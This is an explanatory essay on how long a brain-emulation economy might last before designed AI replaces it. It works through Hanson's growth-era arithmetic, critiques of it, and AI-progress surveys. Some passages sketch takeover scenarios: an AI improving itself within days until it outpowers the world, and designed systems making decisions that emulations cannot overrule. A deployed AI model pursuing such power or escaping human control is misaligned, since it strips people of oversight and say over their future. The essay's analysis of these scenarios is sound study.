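# How long an era of brain emulations would last before designed AI takes over

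## Brain emulations, designed AI and three ways to count an era's length

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave much as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what would follow if emulations could be made cheaply. In his scenario, these "ems" would displace humans in most jobs, and the economy they ran would last a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it. Other writers put the figure at a few hours, see no reason for emulations to be replaced quickly, or doubt that they will ever run the economy. These writers disagree about neuroscience, computing and economics, but some of the spread in their estimates arises because they use "the length of the era" to mean different things.

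### Emulations and designed AI

The standard technical description of brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Microscopes first image a preserved brain, slice by slice, finely enough to show the connections between nerve cells. Workshop participants broadly agreed that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces the cells, finds the synapses and estimates how each component responds to signals. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

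To emulate a brain, builders need a complete enough list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They do not need to understand how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson, interviewed by John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compared this to writing an emulator that lets a new computer run an old machine's programs without anyone working out how those programs work. The approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail makes no difference to behaviour. If there is no such level, emulation is infeasible.

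*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, not just a person's output. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it was gone. The field is a long way from building such an emulation of a person. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

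Economists would care about brain emulations mainly because they are cheap to copy. Once one emulation can do a job, another costs only the hardware to run it on. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander describes a company that fills a thousand programming jobs by finding one very smart, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. With labour in unlimited supply, wages fall towards the rent on the hardware. Since factories can then produce workers as fast as they produce machines, Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, compared with roughly every fifteen years now.

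Emulations can also run at different speeds. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, which costs about twice as much, but the same amount of memory. Slowing a mind down therefore saves money until memory makes up most of the cost, which sets a lower limit on speed. Hanson's middle estimate of that limit was a ten-billionth of human speed. He expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed.

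In Hanson's picture, the typical working em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. A slower em's job would change before its career was over, because the economy changes so fast, while a faster em would have to sit closer to its colleagues to talk without a lag. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is about 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and returns in a ten-thousandth of a second, which the em would experience as a tenth of a second. This all assumes hardware that can reach these speeds at a tolerable price.

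Designed AI is AI that engineers build and train without copying a particular brain. Hanson calls it "the usual AI", and other writers say "de novo". Today's language models count as designed AI even though they learn from human writing, for the same reason that the diary model does. Hanson told Horgan that people who write a program directly can specify the program's goals, whereas an em inherits its desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. An em is also hard to improve. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when ems arrive, so owners can make only limited tweaks and cannot usefully reorganise the mind. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), Peter McCluskey ranks this kind of assumption, that human-level minds stay hard to understand, among the most uncertain in Hanson's book.

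Anders Sandberg points out in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that copyable labour makes the economy grow radically, whether brain emulations (ems) or designed AI supply it. Emulations already provide such labour, so designed AI would have to be cheaper or better than they are to end the era.

### When the era begins and ends

An emulation era is a period in which emulations do most of the world's paid work, or some large stated share of it. It may begin later than the first successful emulation, which might cost far more per hour than the person it copies. One of the higher levels on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success criteria is an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. That comes closer to marking the start of the era, but whether emulations take over most work still depends on their price. Hanson starts his "age of em" when ems are "cheap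 enough to displace humans on almost all jobs".

In Hanson's scenario, humans can't earn wages but live well on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but the total they own rises fast. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought it bizarre to call such people marginalized, and asked readers to imagine foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90% of the industrial world's assets. His objection doesn't change when the era starts, since nobody disputes who does the work, but it shows that income from work is a poor guide to who is in charge.

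The end of the era is harder to define. Hanson's definition runs until the economy changes again into something he says he cannot name. That need not be designed AI, so forecasts about designed AI need a more precise end point. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he guessed that ems might find a better language for expressing brain states, or market-like tools for pooling their beliefs, and that either might lead to the next era, though he called these crude speculations.

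The simplest way to measure the era's length is to end it when the first designed AI reaches human level. Hanson does this in a post on Overcoming Bias that counts how many times the economy would double between the first brain emulations ("ems") and that moment. This endpoint is convenient because it has a date. But an AI that can match a person at every task may cost much more to run than an em, in which case ems would still do nearly all the work.

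One can instead count the era as over when emulations earn less than some share of world income. Hanson framed a bet in roughly these terms in another post on Overcoming Bias: within a set number of doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, more than X percent of world income will pay for em work for some period. He left X open, and thought his picture would stay relevant even if ems collected only 10 percent. The choice of X changes the era's end date, by a lot if the decline is slow.

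The era could also be said to end when emulations lose control of events. In the extreme scenario, one small team's AI improves itself within days to months until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson describes this scenario in order to reject it, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Control can also decline gradually. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a kind of being can be outcompeted by running out of resources and dying out, or it can survive without shrinking in number while its share of population and wealth keeps falling. Emulations in the second position would fail an income test long before they disappeared. Whether they would still decide anything depends on whether their property rights held, and Bostrom doubts those rights would hold in the long run. This end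 point is the hardest to date because no statistic records the loss of control, but it is probably the one that matters most for safety.

In one hypothetical history, emulations become cheaper than human workers in month 0 and quickly take nearly all jobs, and the economy doubles every month from then on. In month 7 a laboratory builds a designed AI that can do anything a person can, but the hardware is so expensive that few customers want it. The price falls, and by month 12 emulations earn less than a tenth of world income. Some emulations still own large firms and hold high office until month 15, when designed systems start making decisions that no emulation can overrule. People who agree on all these events could still say the era lasted 7, 12 or 15 months, depending on whether they end it when designed AI matches human abilities, when emulations lose most of their share of income, or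 when they lose control over decisions.

The emulations in this history may also get richer while their share of world income falls. If they earned 90 percent of it in month 7 and just under 10 percent in month 12, their total income rose to about three and a half times its earlier level, because the economy grew 32-fold in between. The order of events can change too. In the runaway scenario that Hanson rejects, control passes within days to months of the decisive breakthrough, possibly before wages have had time to change.

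In a less clear-cut case, nothing displaces the emulations, but they turn into something else. Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that buy in arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives, from specialised modules that outperform the originals. Those that keep doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, lose ground. He allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human-sized, because each module may need tailoring to fit the others, but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by imagining cruder changes, such as simulated stimulants aimed at one part of the brain and a switch on each worker's reward centre, possibly controlled by the employer. He sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of emulations altered that far and an economy with no humans in it.

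Hanson's assumption that only limited tweaks will work rules most of this out, at least for a while. Without that assumption, when the era ends depends partly on how minds are classified. An emulation is a model of a particular person, and a mind assembled from other suppliers' parts is at some point no longer an emulation, but no event marks the change. One observer could say the era was still going while another said it had ended before anyone built a designed AI.

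### Objective time, subjective time and doublings

Even with an agreed start and end, there are three ways to measure the era's length. Objective time is ordinary clock time, as biological humans live it. Subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it. The third measure is the number of times the whole economy doubles in size.

Suppose the era lasts 12 months, the economy doubles each month and the typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. That is one objective year, 1,000 subjective years and 12 doublings. Twelve doublings multiply the economy by 2¹², or 4,096, and at today's fifteen years or so per doubling the same growth would take about 180 years. In general, an era of *T* years holds *sT* subjective years for a mind running at *s* times human speed, and *T*/*d* doublings if the economy doubles every *d* years. The invented history comes out like this:

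| End point | Objective time | Subjective time at 1,000× | Doublings | Growth of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First human-level designed AI | 7 months | about 580 years | 7 | 128-fold |
| Emulations earn under a tenth of world income | 12 months | 1,000 years | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| Emulations lose control | 15 months | 1,250 years | 15 | 32,768-fold |

Objective time matters for anything biological humans have to do, such as passing a law. Subjective time is the better measure of how far the emulations' own culture could drift. Doublings of the economy are useful for comparing the era with earlier periods of history. Hanson argues that they also track technical progress, because the economy grows mostly by innovation and doubles only when abilities across all sectors have on average doubled. He adds that part of an em economy's growth would come from simply making more ems,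 so a doubling then might reflect less innovation than a doubling now.

On the subjective clock, the era's length depends on how fast a mind runs. A retired em that saves money by running at a thousandth of human speed would live through the 12 months in about nine hours. One at Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed would experience three thousandths of a second, and Grace remarks that such minds would in effect jump straight into whatever comes next. Changing the typical speed changes the era's subjective length but may not affect the other two clocks. Hanson lists among the myths about growth the idea that faster minds should by themselves make the economy grow much faster. A mind at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much computing as 1,000 minds at human speed, so an employer buys the same amount of thought either way.

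One mind thinking for 1,000 years and a thousand copies thinking for one year both add up to 1,000 years of thought, but they can achieve different things. The single mind can build each step on the last, and in principle could revise one piece of software or one theory for the whole thousand years. The copies can try a thousand approaches, but each is limited to a year's work plus whatever it learns from the others. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, so 1,000 years of continuous work would need a succession of younger minds. Neither arrangement speeds up a chemical reaction or the building of a factory. A forecast that emulations will do a million years of research in one objective year could therefore describe very different research programmes, such as a thousand minds at 1,000 times human speed or a million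 at ordinary speed.

Nearly all these forecasts are conditional on emulations arriving before designed AI reaches human level, which few researchers now expect. Even Hanson, in an article that discusses GPT-3 and DALL-E as current news, thought emulations were only "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to get there first. Someone can therefore accept a forecast of "a year or two" and still think the era is very unlikely to happen.

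There are four main answers. Hanson estimates a year or two from the pattern of past growth eras, and gets a similar figure, about ten months, from how much progress he thinks designed AI still needed. Others reply that the era would end almost at once, because fast, copied researchers would soon build designed AI. Hanson reports a version of this argument in which designed AI appears "a few hours later", and the debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes an essay by Carl Shulman called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Hanson has also argued for a long overlap, in which emulations and designed AI share the world's work and the balance shifts gradually. The fourth answer is that there will be no emulation era, because designed AI will come first and any later emulations will enter an economy it already dominates.

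## One or two years: the estimate from past growth eras

Hanson's figure of a year or two comes from economic history, not from brain science or computing. He found that the world economy had gone through a few long periods of steady growth over the last two million years, separated by abrupt accelerations, and estimated how long the next period would last if it resembled the earlier ones.

### The pattern in past growth

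The source is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which sought a single series for world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back to the first humans. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated earlier output from population, because for most of history people lived close to subsistence and total output rose and fell with their numbers. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points, only two of them older than 10,000 BC.

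He then described the series as a sequence of "growth modes", each with a constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows fast enough to eventually dominate it. His preferred version has three modes (hunting, farming and industry), and each changeover can be sharp or gradual. In the fitted curve, farming displaced hunting fairly abruptly, but industry blends with farming so slowly that it becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. Because of this slow changeover, the fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, although the actual world economy has taken about 15 years to double. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses the observed 15 years and rounds the other figures.

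| Era | Doubling time in *The Age of Em* | Doubling time in the 2000 fit | Doublings of world product in the 2000 fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

When the economy's doubling time fell from 250,000 years to 1,000, growth became 250 times faster, which is about eight doublings of the growth rate. When it fell from 1,000 years to 15, growth became 67 times faster, or about six doublings. Within each era, by the book's count, the economy doubled seven to ten times. Hanson suggests that each era had a faster way of spreading innovations, which became possible only once the previous society had reached a certain scale. Farming, for example, let people settle, accumulate tools and trade over longer distances, but it first needed a dense and reliable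 food supply.

### From the pattern to a year or two

If the next change speeds growth up by as much as the last two did, a factor of 2⁶ to 2⁸, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between about 3 and 12 weeks. If the new era also lasts for seven to ten doublings, it would end after between 5 months and 2.3 years.

| Growth rate rises by | New doubling time | Seven doublings | Ten doublings | Sixteen doublings |
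| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2⁶ (64-fold) | 12 weeks | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 2⁷ (128-fold) | 6 weeks | 10 months | 14 months | 1.9 years |
| 2⁸ (256-fold) | 3 weeks | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |

The last column is there because Hanson sometimes adds an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about sixteen times before humans appeared.

"A year or two" lies towards the long end of this table. In the book, Hanson puts ten doublings within a year or two, which implies a doubling time of about 5 to 10 weeks. In a talk about the book, however, he described the economy as doubling roughly every month for a year or two. At that rate, ten doublings take ten months, and a two-year era would contain 24 doublings, more than he counts in any past era, including the era of animal brains.

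The estimate also depends on the doubling time used as the starting point. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes a new doubling time of about two weeks. The figure comes from Hanson's 2000 paper, where he divided the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, rather than the observed 15, by the sizes of past accelerations and got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Seven to ten doublings at those rates take between two and five months, so someone who accepts Bostrom's figure and the rule about doublings should expect a much shorter era than the one Hanson describes in his book.

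Hanson himself has moved between the two starting points. His 2006 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives a doubling time of seven to sixteen days for the economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he wrote that a 60- to 250-fold acceleration would cut the doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and his published range fits a starting point of about six years.

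The choice of curve matters even more. Hanson's 2000 paper also has a simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together. It needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson found it hard to say what that mode was. If it is real, some past accelerations were much smaller, and the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The modes in this version lasted between 3.2 and 8.7 doublings. Combining the extremes gives an era of between two months and 35 years.

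The data give little reason to prefer either version. Both have eight adjustable numbers, and their average errors are 1.7 percent for the three-mode version and 1.8 percent for the four-mode one. Hanson also refitted both using only data up to 1900 and checked their predictions for the next century. World product grew 37-fold in that time. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060. But its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, very close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data, and Hanson concluded that his method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

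Hanson's earliest published forecasts had a wider range and slower growth than his later ones. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. A paper of his from the same year cites a median projection from historical trends of a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. That date has passed without such a change. At that rate, an era of seven to ten doublings would have lasted 7 to 20 years.

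Even if the whole framework is right, the next era should quite often fall outside the table's main range. The 2000 paper treats each era's number of doublings as a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. With three past draws, the chance that the next one lands between the lowest and the highest is only one in two, whatever the shape of the distribution. The size of the acceleration has just two past cases among human eras, so the chance there is one in three. If the two quantities are independent, the chance that both land inside their past ranges is one in six. "Five months to 2.3 years" therefore restates the past ranges in different units and is not a confidence interval.

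The length of the era also depends on when it is taken to begin. Hanson counts his year or two from when the economy is already doubling steadily at the new rate, and he allows roughly five years for getting there. The transition could therefore take longer than the era that follows and contain more growth. In the 2000 paper, he sketched a transition as gradual as the industrial one, first noticeable in 2041. By 2047 in this scenario, the economy had grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BC to 2040, which is more than 25 doublings. If emulations do most of the world's work for much of such a transition, the emulation era could last several years even if the steady phase is as short as Hanson thinks, or the seven to ten doublings could happen before any steady phase begins.

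### Workers made in factories

Hanson has a second argument for fast doubling that doesn't rely on historical data. It starts from the cheap copying of minds, an idea already in his *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* (June 1998), he argued that an economy can have a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits the return on capital, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, unless some technology made it happen sooner.

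Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives the clearest version of the argument. Factories can already make enough new equipment to double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Nobody does this for long, because there would be no one to operate the new machines. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of income and the number of workers is fixed, doubling all the capital raises output by only about 26 percent. Growth therefore has to come mainly from innovation, which is slow. If factories can also make the workers, doubling the machines and the workers together doubles output, which can then be used to double both again.

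Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant *A* times the capital stock *K*, which now includes workers. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of output and capital wears out at a rate *δ*, it grows at the rate *sA* − *δ* and doubles every 0.69/(*sA* − *δ*) years. To double every month, it must add capital, net of wear, at a rate of about 69 percent of the existing stock per month.

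Whether it could do so is an empirical matter, and Hanson's own formal model gives much slower growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gave labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. He let the human population grow by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, with computer prices halving every two years, a decline of about 35 percent a year. While humans do the work, the growth rate is

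(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%,

so the economy doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do human jobs, labour's weight moves over to them:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%,

and the economy doubles every 18 months. Most of the acceleration comes from labour, which used to grow with the human population and now grows as fast as falling computer prices and reinvestment allow.

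Hanson called these parameters conservative. Raising the three weights by a fifth brings the doubling time below 6 months. Leaving some jobs that only humans can do, with a weight of 0.05, lengthens it to 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering the weight of human labour just from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. Applying the seven-to-ten rule to the main result of 18 months gives an era of 10 to 15 years.

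More recent work also suggests that an economy using present technology would take much longer than a month to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output data, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the sectors it needs to reproduce itself. With current production methods, it could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion. With moderate saving rates, doubling would take around two years. The calculation assumes no technical progress beyond automation, so it gives a lower bound on growth over a longer period. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes the stock of physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks, but only after progress through robot factories to nanotechnology. An emulation economy might therefore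 plausibly reach a doubling time of a month after a good deal of further invention, but it is less likely to do so in its first year.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies with a common objection to the AK model, which is that this result requires output to grow at least in proportion to capital. If output grows even slightly more slowly than capital, because land, energy or some human service stays scarce, returns diminish and growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace.

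Diminishing returns do eventually slow growth, but that may happen too late to matter here. Suppose output rises with the 0.9 power of capital, and capital starts by doubling every month. After ten doublings, the growth rate has halved. Those ten doublings take a little over 14 months, compared with ten months in a strict AK economy. Mildly diminishing returns would therefore lengthen a short era somewhat, but would stop fast growth only much later. A hard bottleneck that appeared early could stop it sooner.

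Hanson says he bases his estimate that an emulation economy would double every few weeks on both the historical trend and how quickly factories can duplicate their own mass today. The rough agreement between the two is probably the best reason to take the trend seriously. But the factory argument supports only the doubling time. The length of the era also depends on the number of doublings, which Hanson estimates from history alone.

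### An unnamed successor

The calculation estimates when the growth rate will next change, whatever the cause. It does not include designed AI, so it is not a forecast that designed AI will arrive a year or two after the first emulations. In the book, Hanson says the "early em era" might last a year or two, which leaves room for a later era in which emulations are still working but the economy grows in some new way. His separate ten-month estimate does deal with designed AI.

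Emulations don't appear in the calculation either. The 2000 paper is about growth in general, and the labour-from-factories argument applies to any machine that can replace a human worker. If designed AI were the first such machine, the same arithmetic would give an era of designed AI lasting a year or two. The calculation is therefore of very little use for estimating how long emulations would stay competitive with designed AI, beyond suggesting how much economic change might fit into a given period.

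Taken at face value, the pattern also continues indefinitely. If growth sped up by another 64- to 256-fold after an era of one year, the next era would last between one and a half and six days. Hanson mentions that an economy might double in hours, but he insists that such trends can't go on forever, because physics limits how much can be built and discovered. In the 2000 paper he thought fast growth would probably reach those limits within a few decades at most. An emulation era might therefore end because growth had reached those limits, with no successor needed. The seven-to-ten rule then couldn't be used to estimate how long emulations kept their jobs.

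### Whether history came in eras

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls these estimates "clearly fantastic predictions" drawn from poorly understood regularities and only a few data points. In another version of the 2000 paper's abstract, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode. Bostrom, who made the two-week figure widely known, puts little weight on the pattern and thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously. Hanson defended using the pattern anyway, arguing in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to count on every regularity continuing but also foolish to ignore the few concrete guides available.

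One of those regularities, that eras last for a similar number of doublings, already looks doubtful. By Hanson's count in 2008, the economy had doubled nine times under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another transition seemed overdue. World output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, which brings the industrial count to about eleven. If emulations arrive fifty years from now, it will be around fourteen. The 2000 paper had the same problem, since industry would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting.

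Hanson responds by counting differently. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as animal brains did, it would run until the 2070s. If only doublings while a mode is the largest part of the economy count, the farming and hunting eras imply a change in 2067 or 2075, and the brain era implies 2120. These alternatives are reasonable, but he offered them after the simpler count had failed, and the estimate of one or two years rests on the original range of seven to ten doublings. An industrial era of fourteen doublings would be a reason to expect a longer emulation era too. Fourteen doublings take about 1.6 years at six weeks each, and more than three years at twelve weeks each.

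A more basic challenge is that economic history may not have had distinct eras. David Roodman (2020), writing for Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, to world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He included random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Actual output mostly stayed near the middle of the range that the model generated. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar relationship. Hanson had considered a smooth curve of this general kind in 2000, but his best fit had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinite output in 2004.

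The forecast assumes seven to ten doublings at a constant rate, so it fails if growth accelerates continuously. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.55 power of output, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If the economy ever doubled in a month, the next doubling would take about three weeks, and all the remaining doublings would take little more than two months in total. Roodman's model reaches infinite output around 2047, though he doesn't believe that will happen.

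Roodman's results also give Hanson some support. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its projections. Given the history before them, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, and those since 1990 were low. So the nineteenth century looks like a real break, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than continuous acceleration implies, as one would expect in the middle of an era. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman accepted that accelerations may be best seen as episodic. But he objected that nobody has a simple theory that generates such episodes, and that researchers on this question, including Hanson, rarely specify how to judge whether one curve fits better than another.

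Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most data on premodern growth extremely unreliable. One widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seemed to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-off transition was at least as consistent with the data. That counts against Roodman's curve more than Hanson's, but bad data weaken both. Hanson's foraging era, with its two early population estimates, is the least well measured part of either account.

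Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, argued for continuous acceleration. Three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit the data better even if they are wrong, but he thought they fit terribly for the period since 1500, where the data are best. He suspected that people take the idea of eras seriously mainly because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over a few centuries need not look like two exponentials added together, and that American crops such as potatoes and maize gave the Old World a one-time boost that makes the record harder to interpret.

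Hanson has tried to test his eras against archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he noted that many researchers saw a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. His model has no place for one, because it treats foraging as a single mode that gave way smoothly to farming between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He then cited new finds that pointed to gradual change: stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembled much later ones. These finds count against an extra revolution, but not against Roodman or Christiano, who would also predict gradual change.

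Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but he thought it more likely that growth in the earlier eras was a hard-to-characterise mess beneath a rough ceiling, which rose with farming and again with industry. On that view there were distinct eras, and another could begin, possibly with emulations. But the number of doublings in each era would depend on when somebody happened to find the next way of growing, so a forecast of how long emulations would dominate would have to start from whatever was likely to replace them.

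## About ten months: the estimate from the distance left to designed AI

Hanson made such a forecast in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, an Overcoming Bias post he wrote after *The Age of Em*. He was answering readers who expected designed AI to follow emulations within hours. He estimated how far designed AI still had to go, converted that distance into doublings of the world economy, and calculated how fast an emulation economy would complete them.

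### From three centuries to ten months

Hanson thought that at past rates of progress, designed AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and he used three centuries for his estimate. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it doubles twenty times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which take ten months in an economy that doubles every month.

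The estimate depends on converting years into economic doublings, which Hanson uses to measure innovation. By this measure, anything that speeds up the whole economy speeds up AI progress by the same factor, provided AI keeps its pace relative to other sectors. If the doubling time falls from 15 years to one month, the economy grows 180 times faster, and 150 years of AI progress takes ten months.

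"Halfway" was a convenient choice. In the same post, Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive within roughly a century, which would leave two of the three centuries before designed AI, or about thirteen doublings. If emulations take a full century and designed AI takes two to four centuries, the era lasts 7 to 20 months.

He then considered why AI might advance faster or slower than the rest of the economy. Emulations could help AI researchers in particular, by letting them inspect brain circuits and try out variations. Hanson doubted that this would even double the relative speed of AI research, because programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled code. If it did, five doublings would remain instead of ten. But if half of an emulation economy's growth comes from making more emulations, the economy doubles twice for every doubling's worth of innovation, and twenty doublings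 would remain instead of ten. Hanson also expected computer hardware to improve more slowly, relative to other technologies, than in the past. He thought these last two effects would at least offset the help to AI researchers.

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

era length = (*Y* / 15) × (*G* / *S*) × *d*

Here *Y* is the number of years of AI progress still needed when emulations arrive, measured at the pre-emulation pace. *G* is total growth divided by growth from innovation, *S* is how much emulations speed up AI research relative to other innovation, and *d* is the doubling time of the emulation economy. In Hanson's basic case, *Y* = 150, *G* = *S* = 1 and *d* = one month.

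| Years of AI progress left | Doublings left | Era with no adjustment | AI research twice as fast (*S* = 2) | Half of growth from making more emulations (*G* = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 10 | 10 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| 20 | 1.3 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 0.33 | 10 days | 5 days | 20 days |

Assuming 5 years left instead of 150 changes the result by a factor of thirty, compared with a factor of four for Hanson's two adjustments together. Ten days at 1,000 times human speed is about 28 subjective years, a good part of a career for an emulation. But Hanson was defending an era of at least ten subjective centuries, long enough for emulations' culture to change many times.

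The result is also proportional to the doubling time. A critique of the book published by Econlib (2016) argued that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. If that is right, ten doublings take more than ten years. With the 18-month doubling time from Hanson's own formal model, they take 15 years, and even 5 years of remaining AI progress gives an era of six months. Slower growth therefore means a longer era in this calculation, as long as AI progress slows along with the rest of the economy.

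### A survey of about fifteen people

The two to four centuries come from a question Hanson began asking in 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in the summer of 2012 he went back to a conference on probabilistic methods, his old specialty. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

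Over the next five years he put the same question to specialists he met at workshops, talks and private events. He asked how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human level, and whether progress had sped up or slowed down. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight it is easy to define a subfield by the parts that went well.

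AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, which vary widely. Thore Husfeldt thought that work on explanations humans can understand had covered less than 0.5 percent of the distance, which implies more than 4,000 years in total. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1 percent. Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20 percent, which implies a century. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

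AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated the answers and got a median of 372 years, counting from 2020. A single answer of 5 percent given in 2012 produces the same number, because the whole distance would take 400 years, minus the 20 years already covered and the 8 years between 2012 and 2020.

AI Impacts had also asked a larger group of machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016 and got 107 usable answers. The median implied time was 36 years, a tenth of Hanson's. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, so AI Impacts split the answers by experience. The last two columns below show what his calculation gives for each result, again assuming that emulations arrive halfway and the economy doubles monthly.

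| Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 | Years left if emulations arrive halfway | Length of era |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's survey, about 15 people | 372 | 186 | 12 months |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field (8 people) | 142 | 71 | 5 months |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years (38 people) | 86 | 43 | 3 months |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 | 18 | 5 weeks |
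| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 12 | 3 to 4 weeks |

So the same method, applied to data collected in the year *The Age of Em* came out, could already give an era of about a month. Differences in experience explain only part of the gap between the surveys. Only eight people in the larger survey had been in their field as long as Hanson required.

AI Impacts offered two explanations for why veterans gave longer estimates. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or most of the progress may really have been recent, in which case a veteran's average mixes a few fast years with many slow ones. Hanson's data fit the second explanation. Nine of his respondents commented on the trend, and four of them reported acceleration. Three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016 and dated the change to the previous two to five years, about when neural networks with many layers began to outperform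 older methods. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress was accelerating. Dividing twenty years by the fraction covered ignores any such acceleration.

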